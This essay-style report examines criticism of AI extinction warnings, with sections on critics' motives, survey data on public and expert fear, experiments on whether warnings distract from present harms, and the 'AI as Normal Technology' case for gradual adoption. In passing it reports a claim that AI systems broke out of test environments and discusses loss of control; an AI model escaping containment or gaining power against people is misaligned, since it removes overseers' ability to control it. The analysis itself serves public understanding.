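They also put a dilemma to the signatories. If existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres. If the danger needs a scientific advance nobody can foresee, other harms are more urgent. This is a good challenge to a statement that gives no dates, but it overlooks a danger that is some years away and takes years to prepare for. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied to the general complaint by saying that societies can manage several risks at once.

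The science writer Philip Ball, in *Prospect*, is struck by how readily journalists accepted that the people who make AI must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter said only "Wow". Ball thinks AI companies have spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and have come to believe it themselves. He accepts that AI carries risks, including job losses, disinformation and the industry's growing power, none of which requires AI to become powerful enough to replace humanity.

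Alberto Garzón's *Have we lost control over AI?* (2026) gives the most openly left-wing version. Garzón, a former Spanish government minister who now writes an ecosocialist newsletter, believes that the engineers mean what they say. He objects that they talk as if the machine had escaped its designer's control, when a small minority of owners has always controlled it and has power over everyone else. He holds whoever deploys a dangerous system without safeguards responsible for what it does. He is right that responsibility does not pass to the software, but he also says that people program all of an AI system's goals in advance. If Marks is right that developers cannot do that, identifying the person responsible after an accident would not have prevented it.

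The critics accuse different people and allege different motives:

| Critic | Whom they accuse | Why those people warn |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | AI experts, pundits and politicians | They no longer believe in human agency |
| Young | Technologists and educated liberals | Status, and jobs for experts |
| Sankar | Effective altruists in AI companies | A secular religion |
| Messer | People who call AI dangerous | Danger makes them important |
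| Malik | Technology magnates | To escape public scrutiny |
| Lazar and colleagues | Industry leaders who signed the statement | Their proposals would increase their power |
| Ball | The AI industry | It has come to believe its own myth |
| Garzón | The owners of AI companies | Dramatic announcements keep investment flowing |

The right-wing critics mostly want governments to leave AI companies alone, while the left-wing critics want the public to take power away from those companies. (Lewis, who quotes Karl Marx with approval, does not fit neatly on either side.) Some of the motives the critics allege are also hard to combine. Sankar describes true believers, who would be unlikely to run the calculated cover-up that Malik describes. A large group can contain both kinds of people, but evidence that some members are true believers is not evidence that others are running a cover-up, or the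 reverse.

The claim that people will adapt comes mainly from critics of the experts. Lewis, Sankar and Messer trust people to turn AI to good use. Malik and Garzón lack this confidence because they think AI already serves the powerful at everyone else's expense. The full objection, which includes faith in ordinary people's ability to cope, therefore has fewer supporters than the charge of elitism alone.

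### Elite panic

Young writes that elites have panicked over every new technology since the printing press, and he calls this "elite panic". Disaster sociologists usually use the phrase to mean powerful people's fear of the public. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess set out that idea in a 2008 article, *Elites and Panic*, which also discusses elites who panic themselves. Rebecca Solnit brought the idea to a wide readership in her book *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009).

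The idea is that officials expect people in a disaster to stampede, loot or riot, although most people stay fairly calm and help one another. Because of that expectation, officials hold back information or treat survivors as a threat. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, for example, the mayor authorised police and soldiers to kill looters.

"Elite panic" in this sense fits the AI warnings badly, because officials who panic in this way keep bad news from the public, and Coxon published his. The phrase better fits the executives and senior researchers he criticised, who he said choose careful words for the press and admit their fear in private. It also better fits Wells's contempt for the common man, so Malik's essay is the closest of these criticisms to the sociologists' idea.

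Some critics of the warnings fit the description too. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz said that Coxon's vagueness would stoke public fear and lead to "terrible policy", and Lazar and colleagues had objected in 2023 to "alarming the public". They may be right about the policy, but the worry that a frightened public will demand foolish things is much closer to what Solnit described than anything Coxon wrote. By Forlini's account, people responded to his post not with panic but by asking what they could do and telling one another to call their legislators.

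### What a motive can show

The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, attributes extreme hopes and fears about AI to two psychological causes. The first is a deep dissatisfaction with modern life, which makes people long for something to sweep it away. The second is the natural tendency to think that one's own time must be the most important. deBoer says he has to resist this tendency himself, and he lists many movements that were sure the end was near.

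DeBoer may well be right about many believers. But a reader called FionnM, who largely shares his scepticism, objected under one of his essays that people's motives for holding a belief have no bearing on whether it is true. Anyone can invent such a motive for any belief, including a true one. An atheist can say that Christians believe because they fear death, and a Christian can say that atheists disbelieve because they want to sin without punishment, but neither claim shows whether God exists.

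Treating an explanation of why someone holds a view as a refutation of that view is the genetic fallacy. How much a speaker's background should count depends on whether the speaker offers an argument or only testimony.

The truth of Marks's claim that AI systems broke out of test environments does not depend on his salary, education or friends. But readers have to take Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% almost entirely on trust, because he posted no calculation they could check. It is therefore reasonable to ask how good his judgement is and what might distort it.

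Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe and believes an expert is five times as likely to issue a warning if the danger is real as if it is not. The warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 9%. If the expert would have issued the warning either way, for money or prestige, the estimate should stay at 2%. Exposing that motive can therefore remove the extra seven points, but it gives no reason to go below 2%, which critics would need in order to conclude from it that the catastrophe will not happen.

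The critics' motives deserve the same scrutiny. Palantir and Messer's company both sell AI, so Sankar and Messer have a commercial reason to want a relaxed public and light regulation. Young is an odd opponent of elites, since he belongs to the legislature of a country that is deciding how to regulate AI. Malik and Ball have no obvious financial stake in AI, though commentators earn their living partly by being provocative. None of this refutes them, but Sankar's assurance that the fears have no basis in "technical reality" is also testimony, and should be discounted as much as a warning from Anthropic.

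Ball's point about expertise is stronger than the speculation about motives. People who train models for a living see what the models can do before the public does, which is a good reason to listen to them about capabilities. It doesn't make them authorities on how hospitals, trade unions or armies would respond. Any estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone depends on judgements about both machines and society, and Hubinger's expertise covers the first much better than the second. An ordinary nurse or electrician may know things about society that he does not.

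### Whether ours is an unusual time

deBoer also has an argument that doesn't depend on anybody's psychology. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, he supposes that humanity will last 300,000 years in all. A person who lives for 100 years sees only a tiny fraction of that, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for the most important period in history to fall within that person's lifetime. He allows that it could happen, but says it would take extraordinary evidence to show it.

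Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and is one of the people deBoer names, replies in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that this is the wrong way to count. He first corrects deBoer's arithmetic, since 100 years out of 300,000 is 0.033%, not 0.33%. He then points out that different kinds of event need different measures.

An asteroid is equally likely to strike in any century, so deBoer's method works for asteroids. The greatest playwright is more likely to live when there are more people, and about 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Inventions depend on economic and technical progress, which has been concentrated in recent times. Alexander estimates that about 20% of all proportional growth in world output has happened since deBoer was born. After considering other measures, he puts the chance that the most important technical advance so far fell within deBoer's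 lifetime at about 15%. There have been two transformations on the scale he has in mind, farming and the Industrial Revolution, so he doubles this to get a chance of about 30% that another occurs in a given person's lifetime today.

Alexander suggests "maybe 7%" for an apocalypse, with much less confidence. That is the share of all humans so far who would be alive if the world ended tomorrow. He says the number measures how surprised we should be if that happened, and that he does not know how to turn it into the chance that it will.

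Alexander has the better argument about counting. Nuclear weapons could not have appeared in 184,000 BC, so a method that treats that century like the twentieth misses something obvious. His numbers are rough because they depend on which measure of progress is used, and the 30% is the probability of a great transformation, which people might well survive. But he only needs to show, and does show, that the starting probability is not so small that we can ignore evidence about AI itself.

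Another reason for doubt is the long record of false alarms. James A. Lewis, in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, lists predictions of famine, overpopulation and peak oil that did not come true, and argues that laws based on exaggerated fears of AI would hurt poorer people more than elites. This record justifies some caution about new warnings, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, since nobody would survive to record a correct prediction. Lewis also lists a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, which is a strange choice because, by his own count, Covid-19 then killed seven million.

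### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics have two explanations for why an AI company would warn that its product might kill people. The warning makes the product sound powerful, which attracts investors, and it encourages complicated regulation that only large companies can afford. Two weeks before he signed the 2023 statement, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to regulate AI. Garzón adds that AI companies' share prices have soared through years of such warnings. But they would probably have soared even if the warnings were sincere, because investors and worried engineers are both responding to systems that keep getting more capable.

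Coxon's finances make it unlikely that he is trying to sell AI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company vested. He still has a financial interest in OpenAI, where he owns shares, but a ban on more capable models would presumably lower their value. A ban could help the leading companies by keeping rivals from catching up, but it would also stop the leaders from selling the better models that investors are paying for.

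Amuse on X's partisan newsletter, *Follow the Power*, sets out a more elaborate suspicion, which it credits to the White House adviser David Sacks. It says the *Wall Street Journal* published its story on the resignation about 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and that people from AI safety groups, including Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, were spreading his post within minutes. Some of those groups receive money from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who led an early round of investment in Anthropic. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anybody. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then took advice from friends and people in AI safety.

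Someone probably planned the publicity, as campaigners for most causes do. That helps explain why so many people saw the post, and it is a reason not to judge the post's truth by its number of views. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, makes the same point using Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of the availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a very similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views, and the case for worrying did not become many times stronger between his resignation and Coxon's.

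Marks says developers keep building AI despite the risk partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first. On his account, money better explains why companies carry on than why their staff raise the alarm.

### Critics of their own employers

Many of the people who issued these warnings have criticised the companies that employed them, which people in marketing do not usually do. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had come second to "shiny products". In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development, and Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he said that it had no plan for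 aligning superintelligence.

This is good evidence that the fear is sincere but weaker evidence that it is correct, and Coxon added little to the evidence that it is correct. He revealed no documents or incidents, as Lorenz and other journalists complained, and he rejects the label of whistleblower. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. So when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he was criticising the race itself, not exposing hidden misconduct.

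The witnesses also may not be fully independent. Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at an expensive school in Oxford, studied mathematics at Cambridge and then joined the London rationalists, a community that prizes rigorous reasoning. Three of the six members of his team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, went on to work for AI companies, including Coxon himself. Another of the three, Joe Benton, left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned and publicly supported his account. Agreement among a hundred people who learned to worry from the same few books and friends is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred who reached the same conclusion separately. People who think the danger absurd are also unlikely to apply for a job preventing it, so a company's safety team will contain more than its share of worriers.

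This part of the charge of elitism holds up best. It is a reason to give some weight to the opinions of people who have never met an AI researcher or read Bostrom. But after a post with 150 million views, it is harder to find people whose opinions of AI the warnings haven't influenced.

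## What surveys show about who fears AI

In American surveys, AI experts worry less about AI than the general public does. The evidence on income and education is more mixed, but it doesn't show that fear of AI is confined mainly to an elite either.

### Experts and the public

The most careful comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. They recruited the adults by randomly sampling home addresses, and the experts by writing to people who had published or spoken at 21 AI conferences, on subjects ranging from technical research to business and ethics.

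| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will harm me personally | 43% | 15% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
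| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | About 60% | 56% |

The public is much more pessimistic about work and about how AI will affect them personally. The two groups' shared concerns are mainly inaccurate information, bias and weak regulation.

Pew's results are good evidence that experts are less anxious than the public about AI in general, but they leave open whether experts take extinction more seriously. None of the questions behind them is about extinction. An expert who thought AI had a 95% chance of making the country richer and healthier, and a 5% chance of killing everyone, might still call its likely effect positive. Some experts may well think something like this. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put a 5% probability on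 outcomes such as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. Pew's survey is also two years old, and its expert figures describe only the people who replied, because there is no full list of AI experts to weight the answers against.

Experts are calmer about AI than the public even though they expect more to happen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI, includes forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute gathered from both groups. Where the two groups' forecasts of AI's abilities differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The public predicted that generative AI would assist 10% of American working hours by 2030, while the experts predicted 18%. (The chapter's list of highlights gives the experts' figure as 80%, apparently by mistake.) The experts also gave a probability about 30 percentage points higher than the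 public's that a transformative technological event would happen by 2040.

The public also worries more than experts do about something close to gradual loss of control. In Elon University surveys reported in the same chapter, 48% of US adults expected AI to do more harm than good to people's ability to make decisions and solve problems by 2035, compared with 30% of experts.

Experts also disagree among themselves. Among the experts Pew surveyed, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked in business. Company experts may know more about what their employers do to keep AI safe, or they may find it easier to trust the people who pay them. Critics who think insiders exaggerate the danger would presumably have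 expected company experts to have less confidence than academics.

### Income, education and country

Lower-income Americans tend to see AI as a threat and higher-income Americans tend to see it as a benefit, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's summary of its results (2025). This difference concerns AI's effects in general, so it doesn't show that poorer people also worry more about extinction. But we would hardly expect it if the elite objection were right about who is afraid.

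A survey in all 50 states seems at first to give the objection more support. The Civic Health and Institutions Project asked in 2025 whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Stanford HAI reports that 46% of college graduates said "not far enough", compared with 34% of people with no more than a high-school education. The figures were 44% for people with incomes of at least $100,000 and 35% for those with incomes below $30,000.

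However, the less educated and poorer groups were hardly more likely to say that regulation would go too far. About 26% of graduates and 27% of people with a high-school education or less thought so, as did 29% of both the richest and the poorest. Almost all of the difference between the two education groups was in the share who were not sure, which was 28% among graduates and 38% among the less educated. Many Americans without degrees are unsure about federal regulation of AI, but that doesn't mean they are relaxed about AI.

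People over 65 were the most likely to say that regulation would not go far enough. But in a poll of Americans by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October 2026, people under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60 (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In the same poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast.

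Party differences in confidence about AI may reflect politics more than views of AI itself. In Rutgers University surveys, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56% (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 2026). Overall confidence barely changed. A Republican president took office between the two surveys, and many people were probably answering partly with him in mind.

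Comparisons between countries give the elite objection more support. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in the spring of 2025, and 52% said that products and services using AI made them nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally more nervous and less excited than people elsewhere. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half the respondents were nervous. Someone in Jakarta could fairly complain that the most anxious people in the debate come from rich Western countries. But many of those people are ordinary Westerners, and Ipsos asked about AI products, which people can be nervous about without fearing any loss of control.

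### How many people fear for humanity

Pollsters have asked Americans about the end of humanity in several ways, and the wording makes a large difference. In a YouGov survey published in December 2025, 77% were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, according to an Axios article quoted in PJ Media's *If AI Were a Politician, It Would Lose in a Landslide* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults, and the margin of error was 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

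People can answer yes to either question without thinking disaster is likely. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably be concerned that it "could" happen. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that, when asked about the size of the risk, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The share was much lower for a more demanding question. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. That survey took place in late May and early June, well before Coxon resigned.

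Roughly three in four Americans feel some concern about human survival, and roughly one in four expects the worst. Even the smaller group includes tens of millions of people, far too many to be an elite. Most of them are not simply taking the word of AI company leaders, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those leaders.

Opinion data has established that fear of AI isn't confined to an elite. But it can't show whether the fear is correct, since few of the 1,202 adults surveyed probably had any special knowledge of whether training gives AI systems goals that nobody intended.

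The public's fears also differ somewhat from Coxon's. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. That is closer to the view of Lazar and colleagues, who thought reckless or malicious people were the more pressing danger.

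Support for a pause depends even more on how the question is asked. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on developing advanced AI until it was proven safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose one of four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down.

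### Concern, priority and behaviour

People can worry about something without thinking it urgent, and can think it urgent without acting on it, but polls about AI are often quoted as if worry, urgency and action were the same.

Only 6% of the voters in Jain's survey named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but did not put AI in their top two, while about 2% thought it likely and did. Roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction therefore put AI in their top two, compared with about one in eighteen of the other voters, so expecting AI to end humanity made almost no difference to whether people treated it as a political priority.

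Jain's title suggests that these voters don't care, which seems too harsh. A voter who can choose only two issues may well pick the rent and the hospital bill, because those are due this month. AI's risks also feel less personal. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40.3% of Americans considered generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% considered it that risky for themselves.

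In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see nothing of their own lives in the warnings. After testing messages on 1,063 people, Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that nearer harms, such as lost jobs, strained relationships and damage to mental health, raise more concern.

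Most people use AI whatever they think of it. More than 60% of US adults say they interact with it at least several times a week, according to Stanford HAI, and Rutgers University found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI. Their worry can still be sincere, because one person who gives up a chatbot loses something useful without noticeably affecting whether a company in California builds superintelligence. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects driverless trucks to take his job, told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

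Some people do resist. Futurism, a technology news site, describes a county meeting in Box Elder, Utah, where sheriff's deputies held back residents angry about a new data centre. It also mentions young people who sabotage AI at work and people who tear down surveillance cameras. They were defending their towns, jobs and privacy, which didn't require believing that AI might wipe out humanity.

Behaviour matters more than the other two for the claim about adaptation. People who use a system daily while wishing that somebody would slow it down are not clearly in charge of it, though critics who trust ordinary people to cope could cite this everyday use as a sign that people are adapting to AI in the usual way. These users mostly ask for human oversight. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 81% would want both a person and an AI tool to read a medical scan, even if the tool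 had proved more accurate.

### Sharma's remark

Four days before Coxon resigned, the Indian columnist Mihir Sharma (2026) wrote in *No fear of the future* that "those who know AI the best fear it the most" while the rest of us do not. He found this surprising for three reasons. Earlier technologies mostly made moderately skilled office workers more valuable, whereas AI threatens to put them out of work. AI also threatens musicians, writers and film-makers, who shape the stories a society tells about itself, so Sharma would expect their alarm to show up in songs, books and television. Finally, the people who own and build AI are afraid of it, and Sharma contrasts them with James Watt, who did not sell the steam engine by warning what it might do to civilisation.

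Sharma wants the public to worry more about AI, while the critics of elitism want it to ignore the people who are worried. Both agree that the fear is concentrated among people close to the technology. If that is wrong, both arguments start from a false premise.

Whether the people who know AI best fear it most depends on who counts as knowing it. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Prospect, has criticised how the news decides who is an expert. Sharma means AI's owners and creators, and several famous ones are afraid, but the conference experts in Pew's survey were far more hopeful than the public. People who use AI also seem to fear it less. YouGov (2026) found in March that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62% of those who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves. This shows that the people who know AI least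 are not the least afraid of it, but it doesn't show that using AI makes people calmer, since those who dislike it may simply avoid it.

The other half of the remark is wrong if fear means concern. Nine months before Sharma wrote, YouGov found that 77% of Americans were concerned about AI as a threat to humanity. Sharma writes for an Indian newspaper, and nervousness about AI rose more in India than in any other country in the Ipsos survey, up 14 points in a year. If he means that people don't treat AI as a priority, he is largely right, since almost nobody ranks it first among their worries. But his evidence is about culture, and the absence of dread in pop songs is a poor guide to how people answer surveys.

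### Do warnings make people anxious or distract them?

Some critics accept that the public is worried but blame the warnings about AI. The Atlas Society, which promotes the ideas of the novelist Ayn Rand, argues that constant talk of "digital minds" and "superintelligence" creates anxiety by suggesting that a new kind of being is about to arrive.

The polls are only a rough test of whether Coxon's post made Americans more afraid of AI. In late September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That was little changed from March, although the post had reached a huge audience in between. But a person could become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer to a question about daily life. YouGov's figure for concern about humanity was slightly higher in December 2025 than Quinnipiac's was after the resignation, but the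 questions differed. Neither comparison suggests that Coxon frightened Americans who had previously been calm, though years of earlier warnings may have contributed to their existing worry.

An experiment can isolate the effect of a warning. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States. They mainly wanted to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content differed.

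The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
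| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years, from 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened, from 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made AI seem more dangerous, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so reading a warning once can raise concern slightly. The headlines also increased concern about immediate harms in the first study, and did not consistently reduce it overall. Participants in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

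The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which fits the distraction hypothesis. The fall was nearly 5% of the scale's range, which is not tiny, but it just missed significance after the correction (an adjusted *p* of 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05). The larger third study did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent distraction, a more modest claim than their title makes.

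The participants were also volunteers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Hoes and Gilardi balanced them for ideology and gender, but they were not a random sample of the population. They read five headlines once, which is very different from hearing about extinction for years. Because they rated each harm separately, they could give all of them a ten, whereas a voter asked for two top issues, or a newspaper with one front page, has to leave something out.

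Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction often mean that it distracts institutions rather than individuals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one version of their argument premise by premise. In this version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from real harms. The paper replies that ChatGPT's success may explain both the investment and the fear, much as with the share prices that Garzón mentions. It adds that more investment would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

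Hoes and Gilardi's experiment cannot show which of these accounts is correct. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the same point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI obscure well-documented social and environmental harms. To test that claim, researchers would have to track budgets and staffing. An agency with ten inspectors might assign eight to extinction risks even if the public remained as worried about biased welfare systems as before.

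## AI as Normal Technology, the case that society will have time to adapt

Critics who say that people will adapt to AI rarely explain how, or how long it would take. The fullest explanation is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, also co-wrote the 2023 reply to the extinction statement with Lazar and Howard. The essay happened to appear two weeks after *AI 2027*, and readers have since treated the two as competing views.

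Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to change mental work roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution changed physical work. But they think this will take decades, and that people can stay in control throughout without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They describe this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They also leave out military AI, a large gap in an argument about control, partly because so much of it is classified.

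The essay argues that obstacles outside the technology will slow AI's effect on the economy, and that people can keep AI systems under control even if nobody learns to align them. These two arguments are easy to confuse, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other.

### Four stages and what slows them

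Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to everyday life into four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Computing costs, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Mistakes in real use are costly, and nobody has written down much of what a workplace knows |
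| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | People have to learn what it is good for and change their habits |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Firms have to reorganise, and laws and professional norms have to change |

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods have improved rapidly. They say their argument would hold even if AI sped up invention without limit, because they think AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use rather than its development.

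Innovation is slower where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, which is then used to improve the cars. That process has taken more than two decades because letting a half-trained car learn from its own crashes would endanger people.

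The number of people who use AI can be a poor measure of how much they use it. The essay reports that in August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The guide adds that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Both figures are now old, but a company can still offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, and most of them may go on working as they did before.

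The guide also explains why AI feels faster than earlier technologies. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet at work or at a friend's house before they could afford it at home. Now every new AI feature reaches them immediately, so they constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they first dismissed this feeling as a bias but later decided they had been wrong.

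Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI most in places like hospitals. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the sepsis. Hospitals are therefore often sensible to wait before trusting a complicated model, and regulators often require them to.

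Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. They draw on the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. One reason was that electricity by itself saved factory owners little. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines. They also had to change how they organised work, which each industry had to figure out by experiment, and how they hired and trained workers, who now had more autonomy.

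Much the same could happen in an office. An AI system that drafts a letter in ten seconds saves little time if the letter then waits three days for a signature. But the comparison is imperfect because an AI system, unlike an electric motor, might help a manager redesign the workplace. Someone would still have to agree to the new plan, so the stages may remain in the same order but take much less than 40 years.

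### Task length and adoption, a worked example

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*) and Anthropic each estimated that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a person, was doubling about every four months. At that rate, if the best AI system could complete four-hour tasks in November 2025, the best system would complete 16-hour tasks by July 2026, two doublings later.

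Over the same eight months, the share of US firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22%, according to data from the same Census Bureau question in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Task length quadrupled while the share of firms using AI grew by about a fifth. At that rate, the share would take about 28 months to double, seven times as long as task length took.

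The share of firms using AI could double only twice more, from 22% to 44% and then to 88%, while the length of tasks AI can complete has no such limit. Comparing how fast the two double therefore doesn't show that AI's abilities are growing seven times faster than its use.

The two figures also measure different things. Task length measures what the best available system can do on a set of test tasks, at a chosen success rate. A survey that asks firms whether they use AI counts a bakery that asks a chatbot for menu ideas the same as a bank that has automated half its paperwork. The bank could use ten times as much AI the next year without changing the national figure.

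A system also does not become four times as useful when the length of the tasks it can complete quadruples. A firm could not hand over its payroll to a system that gets it right 80% of the time, however long the tasks it can handle. The starting figure of four hours is only an illustration, and METR regards measurements beyond 16 hours as unreliable with its current tests.

The gap suggests that most firms are not held back by what AI can't do, since such a large improvement should then have persuaded many more of them to start using it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that better systems don't automatically lead to economic change. It also means that AI can do a growing number of things that most firms have never tried. Slow adoption gives people time, but they are unlikely to use it to prepare for abilities they have never seen.

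The survey is also a poor guide to the danger described in *AI 2027*. If the three leading AI companies automated all their research, the share of US firms using AI would not change, because those companies already use it.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate about superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate. Compared with people who had no technology, people today are already "superintelligent".

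"AI as Normal Technology" divides loss of control into two steps. AI systems would first have to become capable enough to gain great power, and then use that power against people. Those who fear superintelligence generally doubt that anyone could prevent the first step, so they try to prevent the second through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first. For example, a bank can use a system that is very good at detecting fraud without letting it freeze anyone's account.

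"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that AI is unlikely ever to be far more capable than people who use AI themselves. Chess is an exception because speed matters so much in it. The paper argues that much of the error in forecasting elections comes from chance, and that trained teams with simple tools are already close to the best anyone could do. It makes a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. According to the paper, tests in which an AI system persuades people to give to charity don't settle this, because people often give willingly.

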